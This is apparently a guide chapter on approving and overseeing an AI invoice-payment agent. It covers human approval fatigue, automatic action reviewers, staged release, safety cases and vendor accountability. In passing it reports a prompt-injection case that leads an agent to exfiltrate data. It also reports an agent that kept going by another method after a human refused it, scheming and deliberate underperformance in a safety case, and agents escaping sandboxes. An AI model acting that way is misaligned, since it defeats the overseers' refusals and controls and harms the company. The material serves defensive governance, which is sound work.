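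The experiment was only partly randomised. Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between the rules group and the case-by-case group was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruits don't explain the result. However, only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

The rules gave little protection because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. In 56 cases, the assistant asked to take an action that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these requests.

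Some approvals of overreach weren't mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without that call, the approval rates for overreach are still about 32% in the case-by-case group and 61% in the rules group. The comparison isn't exact, because the rules group was asked only about actions that their own rules had marked "ask". Also, nobody's real money or data was at stake.

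If the answer to a request should always be no, the rule should be "never" rather than "ask a person", which leaves the decision to whoever receives the request. In the experiment, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unnecessary look at messages and bank records without stopping any required work, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". The payment and supplier systems should enforce the rule that the invoice agent may not edit bank details, so that a busy clerk cannot approve an exception.

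### What a request has to show

Some harmful actions look innocent on their own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving invoices. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a clerk who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

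In one test, 80 volunteers each saw one of four versions of the approval request, with 20 volunteers per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
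| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether arranging that information around the effect helped further. The adjusted difference favoured the new arrangement by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Where the violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each of the two fullest versions.

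A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new design helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people supervising a programming agent were often very confident while missing defects, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed those defects. A reviewer therefore shouldn't accept clerks' satisfaction with an approval screen as evidence that it works.

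For the invoice agent, the request to renew the document-signing service could look like this:

| Part of the request | Too little | Enough to decide on |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Pay invoice 2291 | Pay $200 and renew a service that the company has not yet agreed to keep |
| Destination | Approved supplier | The supplier's name and account, with the date the account last changed |
| Reversibility | Nothing | The bank can't recall the payment. Contract length: not recorded |
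| Original task | Nothing | Pay for goods and services already ordered, with no new commitments |
| Evidence | The agent's explanation | Links to the invoice, last year's order and the log |

Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone, because their interviewees already weighed this when deciding. If the company's records don't contain the length of the contract, the entry should read "not recorded" rather than give the agent's guess, so that the clerk sees the gap and looks up the length.

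The facts should come from the payment system and the supplier database, because an agent deceived by a planted email will unintentionally give a misleading explanation. Even software that gathers the facts independently can miss something. Hossain and colleagues' monitor for detecting combined effects caught 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked six as unknown. They warn that people may trust a confident but wrong summary, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice the error.

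### Which payments a clerk should see

If a clerk spends three minutes on each payment, approving all 400 takes 20 hours a day, which is full-time work for two and a half clerks. Each would answer about 160 requests a day, far more than the number at which Anthropic's testers had mostly stopped noticing danger. Approving only the riskiest 5%, or 20 payments, takes one hour.

Ordinary software, not the agent, should choose those 20 from the company's own records. It could pick out:

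- the first payment to a new supplier
- any payment to an account that has changed in the past month
- any renewal, and any payment against an order from an earlier year
- any invoice that closely resembles one the company has already paid

The fourth rule would catch the supplier's agent that reissues an unpaid invoice under a new number. The third would catch the subscription if someone had dated last year's order correctly.

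Sending fewer payments to the clerk means letting the agent complete more of them alone. In the earlier example, a cap of $50,000 a day left 90 invoices of about $2,000 each for a clerk to release, which would take four and a half hours at three minutes each. To leave only 20, the company would have to raise the cap to about $190,000. This would save three and a half hours of work a day, but some companies would rather pay for the clerk's time than let the agent pay out $140,000 more before the daily check.

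An early approval request can replace many later ones. If an employee confirms a change of bank details by telephone, the company doesn't need to question every later payment to that account. Five changes a week would require five phone calls, which protect against redirected payments better than a clerk who sees familiar supplier names on 400 payments a day.

Collecting the decisions in one place can also help. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The company could similarly hold the day's payments until 4 p.m., so that the clerk examines the 20 risky ones in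 one sitting and can still cancel any of the others.

The share of work that people should review depends on the agent, and the agent's overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The 5% used here is an assumption, and the company should adjust it once it knows how many bad payments are among the other 95%.

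### Who decides, and what a refusal does

The clerk needs an hour set aside for these decisions and the freedom to say no without getting into trouble. A clerk whose manager counts invoices paid per day, or who has to explain every delay to an angry supplier, has a strong reason to approve. The person who requested the purchase shouldn't also approve it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising automated systems wears down the skills that supervision requires. They want employers to train people to recognise fatigue, rotate the work and preserve their expertise, and developers to add deliberate friction at important moments. Their position paper draws on older research into automation and doesn't test the proposals on agents, but they are easy to try. Two clerks could alternate days, and each could process a few invoices by hand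 every week to stay familiar with what a normal one looks like.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The screen could therefore show the clerk the order and the invoice first, and show the agent's recommendation only after the clerk has made a choice.

The company also has to decide what happens after a refusal. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another method, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. The clerk therefore needs to be able to refuse either one method or the result itself. If the clerk rules out the renewal, the software should cancel the agent's authority for that invoice, or the agent might try again under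 another purchase order.

When an agent asks a clerk to approve a payment, the approval should cover only the exact amount and account the clerk saw, and silence should count as a refusal. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a clerk who has approved 30 payments to one supplier may have been too tired to check 20 of them carefully.

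### Checking that the approval step works

A tester can check in an afternoon whether the payment system enforces approvals, though checking how well people review the requests takes longer. The tester tries to send a risky payment with no approval, with an approval for a smaller amount, and with an expired one. The system should refuse all three.

The existing logs are a good place to start. A clerk who gets 20 requests a day makes 400 decisions in a month of 20 working days. If the clerk refuses only two (0.5%), it could mean that the clerk isn't reading the requests, or that only two of the payments were bad. The time per decision helps to show which. If the median is four seconds on requests that should take three minutes, the clerk can't be opening the invoices.

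People also intervene by cancelling payments and stopping runs, so the company should count these along with refusals. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often.

Planted test cases measure more directly how often clerks approve requests they should refuse. The company adds some of these requests, such as a payment to an account that changed the day before, and sets the payment system to discard them even if a clerk approves them. Ten a month would be about one request in 40. If the clerks refuse all 30 planted requests in the first three months, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of such cases. If they approve six, the estimated miss rate is 20%, and the company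 needs to change the screen or the workload.

The details of the test affect what it can show:

- **Difficulty:** Some planted cases should be obvious, and others should come to light only when the clerk opens the purchase order. A clerk who runs the same generic check on everything will miss the second kind.
- **Timing:** The cases should fall throughout the clerk's hour, since attention may fade towards the end.
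- **Rarity:** Half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, so their participants had good reason to be suspicious. A clerk who sees one bad request in 40 will probably miss more.
- **Good payments:** The tester should also count how many legitimate payments the clerk refuses. With the fullest display, Hossain's participants refused about 14% of the legitimate requests, which would hold up nearly three good payments a day out of 20.

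Clerks should know that some requests are tests, but not which ones. If managers punish every miss, clerks will protect themselves by refusing anything unusual. Until the approval step has passed its tests, the reviewer should treat it like any other untested control when calculating the maximum completed effect.

The published studies can't replace a company's own test. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real settings, and most controlled studies use artificial tasks. None of the studies described here tested accounts clerks.

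### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a second AI model that decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead. Anthropic made one the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. In the design Anthropic described earlier that year, low-risk actions such as reading a file need no review. A fast filter blocks any other action that seems doubtful, and the model then reasons more carefully about the blocked actions. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so neither can persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software refers the decision to a person.

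People who are already tired of approving commands add very little as a second check, even behind a good filter. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

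Anthropic also reports that the earlier version of the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated an instruction to tidy up proposed code as consent to overwrite the project's history.

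Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

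OpenAI's similar reviewer for Codex checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with this reviewer than with manual approval. The reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks. It caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions.

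Both companies sell these agents, and customers are likely to use an agent more if it interrupts them less. But both companies advise against relying too heavily on the reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer does not guarantee security, that testers had misled it into approving commands, and that it is never shown what the agent does inside the sandbox.

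In independent tests, accuracy varied widely between reviewers. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight reviewers, mostly built on small open models, the same actions with and without valid authorisation. Two were right in all 160 cases, while another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions. When one small model had to give its reasons in a set format, it failed to produce a usable decision in about three-quarters of cases, and each failure blocked the action as if the reviewer had refused it. A company that counts only blocked actions would mistake these failures for successful refusals.

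Adding reviewers can make results worse. In a larger set of 1,215 requests, Jing and colleagues added a second reviewer after the best one. The second reviewer removed the only wrong approval but also refused 171 legitimate requests.

Stronger models haven't solved the problem either. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested on 100 pairs of cases whether agents could tell authorised business requests from unauthorised ones. The best of 11 set-ups, running GPT 6.2 Astra, handled both cases in a pair correctly only 59.8% of the time. These agents were doing the work themselves, so a model used only for review might do better.

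The effectiveness of an automatic reviewer also depends on what happens after it flags an action. In Yan's experiment, the model passed all seven overreach actions to a person every time, but participants approved them 46.1% of the time. Blocking those seven actions outright would have been safer, but the model also flagged three actions that the tasks required, so blocking everything it flagged would have stopped those too.

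An automatic reviewer like Anthropic's would suit the invoice agent less well than it suits a programmer. It checks each action against the user's request, but the invoice agent usually starts work when an email arrives, so there may be no request to check against. The company could give the reviewer the purchase order instead. The reviewer also doesn't see the emails, so it couldn't tell whether a new account number came from the supplier or from a fraudster. If it did see them, a planted instruction might mislead it along with the agent.

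The company could still use one on the 380 payments that no clerk examines, letting it hold payments but not release any of the risky 20. If it wrongly held 0.4% of the 380, as Anthropic's did with ordinary actions, the clerk would have one or two more payments to check each day, which would take about five minutes. The payment system's limits would still apply to any payments it wrongly let through.

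## Making and recording the approval decision

Once the tests are finished, somebody has to decide whether the agent may run, and on what terms.

### Who decides

The person who approves an agent should have the authority to accept the worst loss it could cause. Most companies already limit how much each manager may spend or sign for, and the same limits can determine who approves an agent. For example, a manager who may commit the company to $50,000 can't approve an agent that could pay out $2 million before the next check, but the finance director might be able to.

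| Risk tier | Who decides | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The manager of the agent's owner | The agent's record, and a test showing that it can't complete a consequential action |
| Middle | The head of the department, after a security reviewer has reported | The same, plus the harmful paths, the test results for each control and a way to stop the agent |
| High | An executive with authority to accept the loss, advised by security staff | All of this, plus red-team results, a plan for staged release and an assurance case (explained below) |

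The person who asked for the agent shouldn't decide alone. A security team isn't ideal either, since it gets the blame for a breach but gains little from a useful agent. An executive who answers for both the department's costs and its losses has a reason to weigh the two. If the main danger is a leak, the person responsible for the data should also have to agree.

Sub-agents can bypass these levels. Architecture & Governance's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that starts a sub-agent to make a payment above the first agent's level, and nothing checks whether the payment exceeds that level. An approval should therefore set a limit for every sub-agent, and software must enforce it.

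### The evidence file

An executive won't read every test log, so the first page of the evidence file should give the maximum completed effect with and without the untested controls, and then list every control that failed. The agent's record, the traced paths, the full test report and a list of what the reviewer couldn't examine can follow.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a test plan that sets the minimum acceptable results and number of runs and identifies the likely failures each test may miss. The team should write this plan before testing starts. If the accounts department chose its pass mark after learning that the agent had obeyed two of 100 false emails, it would probably choose one that allowed a 2% failure rate.

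### The four possible decisions

An approval should cover one version of the agent and specify the work it may do, the tools it may use and the limits on it. If the finance director approves "the invoice agent", somebody may later assume that the approval included payroll.

Approval with conditions works best when the agent can't start until the team has met them. For example, the finance director could bar the agent from making payments until the supplier database is set up to block its edits to bank details. Conditions that fall due after launch are weaker, because the team has less reason to meet them once the agent is running. The company can strengthen them by having the agent's credentials expire on the due date unless security staff confirm that the conditions have been met.

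A limited trial makes sense when only real use can settle the remaining doubt, such as whether clerks will notice the agent's mistakes. It needs an end date, a cap on losses and a question to answer. Otherwise it can turn into permanent use that nobody approved.

The finance director should refuse the invoice agent as first described, because it can change a supplier's bank details and pay out $2 million before anybody checks. The director should also state what would change the decision. Sometimes the company can't make the necessary change itself. If the invoice agent were safe only when suppliers' agents behaved well, the director couldn't make that a condition of approval and would have to restrict the invoice agent or refuse it.

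Whatever the decision, the record should include who made it, the version of the agent reviewed, the evidence they relied on, the risks they accepted and the changes that would require a new decision. If the security reviewer objected, the record should also include the objection and the reply.

### Releasing the agent in stages

In a staged release, the agent gains authority only as evidence accumulates. OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate" before each increase, at which the team documents how the agent could fail, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. Monitoring and recovery should also be ready for the new level. For the invoice agent, the stages might be:

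| Stage | What the agent may do | Most it can pay alone in a day | Evidence needed to move on | Sign that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | Process live invoices while clerks make the payments | $0 | 3,000 invoices with no attempt to pay a wrong account or pay without an order | One such attempt, which restarts the count |
| Preparation | Prepare 100 payments a day for clerks to release | $0, if the clerks check them | Clerks refuse all 30 planted bad payments | A clerk releases a bad payment |
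| Small payments | Pay invoices itself, within a daily cap | $5,000 | 20 working days with no payment to a wrong account or without an order | One such payment |
| Normal use | The same, with a higher cap | $50,000 | None, until the next review | One such payment, or more ordinary errors than clerks used to make |

At 400 invoices a day, the shadow trial takes about eight working days. If the agent has no failures, the company can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 similar invoices. In the third stage, the agent might make 50 payments a day of $100 each, or 1,000 in all. With no failures there, the company could only be 95% confident that the rate is below about three in 1,000. But only real payments can reveal that a supplier never received the money. Staff should phone a sample of suppliers to check, since some may take weeks to complain.

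These counts are weak evidence about attacks. A fraudster might ignore an agent that can pay $5,000 a day but try harder once it can pay $50,000, so the red team should test the agent again before the cap rises. OpenAI also recommends practising incident response before an agent gets broad autonomy, with scenarios such as a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

If the agent makes a wrong payment, staff should return the agent to the preparation stage while the team looks for the cause. If the payment system failed to enforce a limit, staff should stop the agent altogether, because the earlier stages depend on the same system.

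### An assurance case for the invoice agent

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns safety, and the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts: a claim that is either true or false, evidence such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

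Approval requires an argument as well as a folder of test results. The evidence file may contain a perfect test of the $50,000 cap, but the finance director also needs a reason to believe that every payment goes through the system that enforces the cap. Once somebody writes that reason down, a critic can look for a payment that bypasses the system.

The main claim for the invoice agent could be that this version is acceptable for paying invoices with open purchase orders, within a cap of $50,000 between checks. Four smaller claims would support it:

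| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay more than $50,000 between checks | The payment system counts payments by all the agent's copies and resets the cap only after a clerk's check | A test program took the model's place and tried large, repeated and simultaneous payments | Another route to the bank, or a clerk who completes the check without looking |
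| The agent can't redirect a supplier's payments | Only staff can change bank details, after telephoning the supplier | The database refused the agent's edits, and call records match the changes | A fraudster who deceives the employee |
| The agent can't commit the company to a new contract | It can pay only for goods or services that staff have recorded as received | The payment system refused test renewals that matched old orders | Staff who record a renewal as received |
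| The agent makes no more ordinary mistakes than the clerks | Both processed the same invoices | The shadow trial | A new model, or invoices unlike those in the trial |

If the vendor updates the model, the shadow trial would need repeating. The case's first three claims rest on limits outside the model, so they would still hold, provided nothing else had changed.

The clerks may also be a poor standard for comparison. Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare an AI system with people or older software that nobody ever formally certified, and the clerks may have been paying 1% of invoices twice. The case also does not cover the risk of disclosing supplier data to the company that hosts the model, so the finance director would have to accept that risk separately or ask for another claim that covers it.

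Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that a badly made safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. They criticise AI developers for writing safety cases mainly about the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its dangers throughout its design, and that tests without a crash are only part of the reason. For the invoice agent, this means starting the safety case when the team chooses the tools. A team that had to defend the second claim at that point would probably never have let the agent edit bank details.

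### What an outside review costs and finds

People who write a safety case for their own system tend to look for supporting evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what outside reviewers can add. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and its tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities.

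Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They read it separately, traced their own routes to harm, looked for counterexamples and wrote three opposing cases. They found problems of several kinds:

- **Scope:** DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", or made clear whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.
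- **Purpose:** They couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.
- **Reasoning:** Severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything.
- **Evidence:** The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

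The CrowdStrike example seriously weakens the argument. A second example, a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is less convincing because the reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. The reviewers also had little contact with DeepMind, so internal documents may contain answers to some of their questions about scope. They judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which it may not have been meant to meet. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument.

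At 150 working hours a month, four person-months is 600 hours, which is 30 times the 20 hours the earlier example allowed for reviewing a change to a high-tier agent. That is hard to justify for an invoice agent with a $50,000 cap. It may be reasonable when a failure could ruin the company or seriously hurt outsiders, especially if safety depends on what the model cannot or will not do. It could also be worthwhile for a standard design that 200 agents share, since that works out to three hours per agent.

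A shorter review could still find a lot. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before continuing. One outside reviewer could spend two days on the invoice agent's case, checking what each claim covers and trying to refute the arguments, before anyone pays for a longer review.

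### Approving the plan instead of the agent

All of this assumes that the company approves an agent once and lets it choose its own steps. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei, 2026) argues that the access an agent needs depends on its plan rather than its user, and that the plan changes as the task unfolds. On that view, approving each plan could make more sense than approving the agent for everything it might do.

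*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives another reason to look at plans. Suppose the invoice agent has to check a supplier's account number. It could read the whole supplier record, or it could run a query that returns only whether the number matches. Even if a company minimised the permissions for the first plan, it would grant more access than the second needs, so it should compare the plans before granting anything.

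In practice, people may not read the plans. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), ten software practitioners described how they review programming agents' plans. Six skimmed the plans, limited their time on them or moved straight past them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Checking the result is sensible with code, which a programmer can inspect before using it, but if the agent has already sent a payment, it is too late to catch a mistake before the money leaves.

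Felder and colleagues built a tool that turns a plan into a structured document, in which developers can question assumptions and add tests that the finished work must pass. In a comparison with the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers using the tool focused more on what the software should do and how to verify it. They took longer and felt more in control, though feeling in control is weak evidence that they would stop a harmful plan.

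An agent may also depart from an approved plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which programming agents frequently did so. Approval therefore gives little protection unless software compares the agent's actions with the plan. Wei proposes defining an agent's authority as a set of permitted effects for one task. The invoice agent could then read documents in any order, but a second payment would need new approval.

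Approving 400 plans a day would tire the clerks as much as approving 400 payments. Plan approval is better suited to a long, unusual job, such as moving all the supplier records to a new database. Even then, somebody has to approve the agent itself, because a good plan doesn't show that the agent's logs are reliable or its credentials secure.

Approval also raises the question of who answers for the plan. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that the duties and penalties that restrain employees don't transfer directly to software. The invoice agent's plan is only a prediction of what it will do, while a clerk who proposes a plan is in effect promising to follow it.

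Holding a named person accountable improves safety only if that person can affect the result. For example, blaming a clerk who had ten seconds to review each of a payment agent's plans won't make the next plan safer. The finance director can reasonably answer for the agent's limits and the decision to run it, and the clerk for the few payments they had time to examine.

### Agents bought from a vendor

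A buyer can hand over much of the work of running an agent, but not the decision about what it may do. OpenAI's guide divides the duties roughly as follows:

| Duty | The company runs the agent on a vendor's model | The vendor runs the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the model service | Vendor | Vendor |
| Secure the harness and the machines it runs on | Company | Vendor |
| Protect the agent's credentials | Company | Vendor, for those it stores |
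| Decide what the agent may reach and do | Company | Company |
| Decide which actions need approval | Company | Company |

Mixed arrangements need more care. If the vendor's agent reaches the supplier database through a connector on the company's server, the company still has to secure the connector, even though every request comes from outside.

Before signing, the buyer has the most leverage to ask for evidence:

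- the exact model and harness versions, with notice before either changes
- test results for those versions, including how many times the attackers tried
- the vendor's threat model and past security audits, which OpenAI also suggests requesting
- a test account in which the buyer can try to get past the limits
- logs of every action, in a form the buyer can export
- prompt notice of incidents, including those the law doesn't require the vendor to report

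If the vendor refuses, the buyer should treat the controls as untested and calculate the maximum effect the agent could complete without them. This may be a small customer's only option.

Public information is a useful start. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), released in February, documents 30 widely used agents under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. A buyer could turn these headings into a questionnaire. But the index focuses on the most widely deployed products, so it may well omit a specialist invoice agent, and any entry may describe an older version than the one on sale.

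Vendors may also know more than they publish. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that California's law on advanced AI didn't require the company to report the Hugging Face attack. A buyer who wants to hear about such incidents should have the contract require the vendor to report them.

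### Who answers for harm

According to OpenAI's guide, whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI sells agents, so this view serves its interests, and a court might divide the blame differently. OpenAI's older paper, *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, noted that when several parties could have prevented a harm, each can blame the others. It called for at least one human entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it.

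Legal scholars have proposed several ways to do this. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes Lior's proposal, which starts from the rule that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct. Lior favours strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, and accepts that a developer and a deployer may be liable together. Others would give agents a limited legal personality so that they could make contracts and be responsible for their conduct. That would do little for a supplier with a claim against the invoice agent unless the agent also had money or insurance. Most of these proposals draw on the common law of countries such as the United States and may not apply elsewhere.

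If a fraudster tricks the invoice agent, the company loses the money and then has to recover it from the fraudster, an insurer or perhaps the vendor. For the unauthorised subscription, a court could hold the company to the contract regardless of the company's internal rules if the document-signing service reasonably believed that the agent could act for the company.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified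 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. It might count differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The orders and the lost profits could still matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

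No court has ruled on the claims. If the case goes to trial, the argument about foreseeability will probably depend on what OpenAI's staff knew before July and what they did about it. A company's approval record for its own agent could also become evidence. The record would help a company that had tested the agent's limits and acted on the results, but hurt one that had documented a serious danger and ignored it.

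California is suing over a developer's tests and public statements, so even a clear ruling would leave many questions open for companies that buy agents. For example, the court may not have to decide who pays when a customer's agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account.

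## Monitoring, reviewing again and responding to incidents

The finance director approved one version of the invoice agent for one job within stated limits. Staff therefore have to notice when the agent changes and be able to stop it if it causes harm anyway.

### Which changes reopen a review

Few companies have enough reviewers to examine every change in full. A change needs a full review if it adds a consequential action, removes an approval or an enforced control, or lets new outsiders influence the agent. An automatic check is enough if software can confirm that the change does none of these and that the agent still passes a fixed set of tests. Any other change gets a short review by one person, who spends an hour or two on the paths it affects.

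| What changes | Automatic check | Short review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The same version moves to other servers | A new version, with every important limit enforced outside the model | A new version, where safety depends on what the model refuses to do |
| Tools | A bug fix that leaves the list of actions unchanged | A new action that only reads | A new action that sends, pays, deletes or publishes |
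| Data | More invoices of the same kind | Another internal source | A source that outsiders can write to, or legally protected data |
| Permissions | A lower payment cap | A slightly higher cap | Access to another system that the agent can change |
| Memory | Staff delete old notes | The agent keeps notes for longer within one task | Notes start to carry over from one invoice to the next |
| Autonomy | A clerk sees more payments | A clerk sees slightly fewer | The company removes an approval, or the agent starts new kinds of task |
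| Users | A new clerk joins the department | Another department uses the agent for the same job | Suppliers can give the agent instructions |

For a new model, the short review includes repeating the shadow trial, which takes days to run but little of a reviewer's time. Changes that reduce the agent's access also need the automatic tests. For instance, the agent might match invoices badly if staff withdrew its access to purchase orders.

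The agent can keep working during a review if the company returns it to the preparation stage, where clerks release every payment. The company can then apply an urgent security fix immediately and review it afterwards. Releasing all 400 payments takes the clerks 20 hours a day, so this is practical only for short interruptions.

Software can compare the model version, tool list and permissions with the approved record. This comparison won't detect a change to a hosted model if the vendor keeps the same version number. To catch such changes, the company can run the same 100 test invoices every night. If the agent normally handles 98 correctly and one night handles only 85, somebody should find out why before the agent pays any more suppliers.

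### Detecting a gradual growth of authority

An agent can gain a lot of authority through changes that are each too small for a full review. Suppose the company requires a full review only when the daily payment cap rises by more than 25%, and the accounts department raises it by 20% every quarter:

| | January (approved) | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | $50,000 | $60,000 | $72,000 | $86,400 |
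| Confidential data it can read | Supplier records | Supplier records | Supplier records and contracts | Supplier records, contracts and budgets |
| Payments a clerk sees each day | 20 | 18 | 15 | 12 |

The program that checks for changes should compare every new record with the last one that passed a full review, and only another full review should replace that baseline. If it compares each record with the previous one, it will find only small changes. Compared with January's record, the cap is 44% higher by July, enough to require a full review. By October the agent can pay 73% more, read two more kinds of confidential document and make more payments that no clerk sees.

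The comparison depends on accurate records, so the permissions should come directly from the payment system, the mail server and the supplier database.

An agent's authority can also grow in practice while its permissions stay the same. If a new model settles disputes that the old one passed to a clerk, fewer invoices will reach the clerk. A drop from 32 a day to 12 would be too large to explain by chance. The new model might be better at matching invoices, or it might be making decisions nobody authorised it to make, so a reviewer should read some of the invoices it no longer passes on.

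Permissions that the agent hasn't used for three months are candidates for removal. Some will turn out to be necessary, such as access that the agent needs only at the end of the tax year.

### What the logs have to connect

When a payment goes wrong, the company needs to trace it from the money back to whoever authorised the work. That takes four linked entries, all carrying the same task number:

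| Entry | What it records for the invoice agent | What the company can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The clerk who started the task, or the email that started it and the employee who approved that automatic rule | Who had authorised the work |
| Task | The purchase order, the supplier and the payment limit | Whether the payment belonged to the task |
| Action | The agent's version, the exact tool call, and whether a control allowed or refused it | What the agent tried to do |
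| Effect | The payment system's own entry, with the amount, the account and the bank's confirmation | What happened to the money |

The last entry has to come from the affected system because the harness may record it incorrectly. In the earlier example of a missing confirmation, the harness would log 20 failed attempts while the payment system logged 20 payments of $5,000. The log should also include refused calls, since they may be the first sign of an attack or a misunderstanding.

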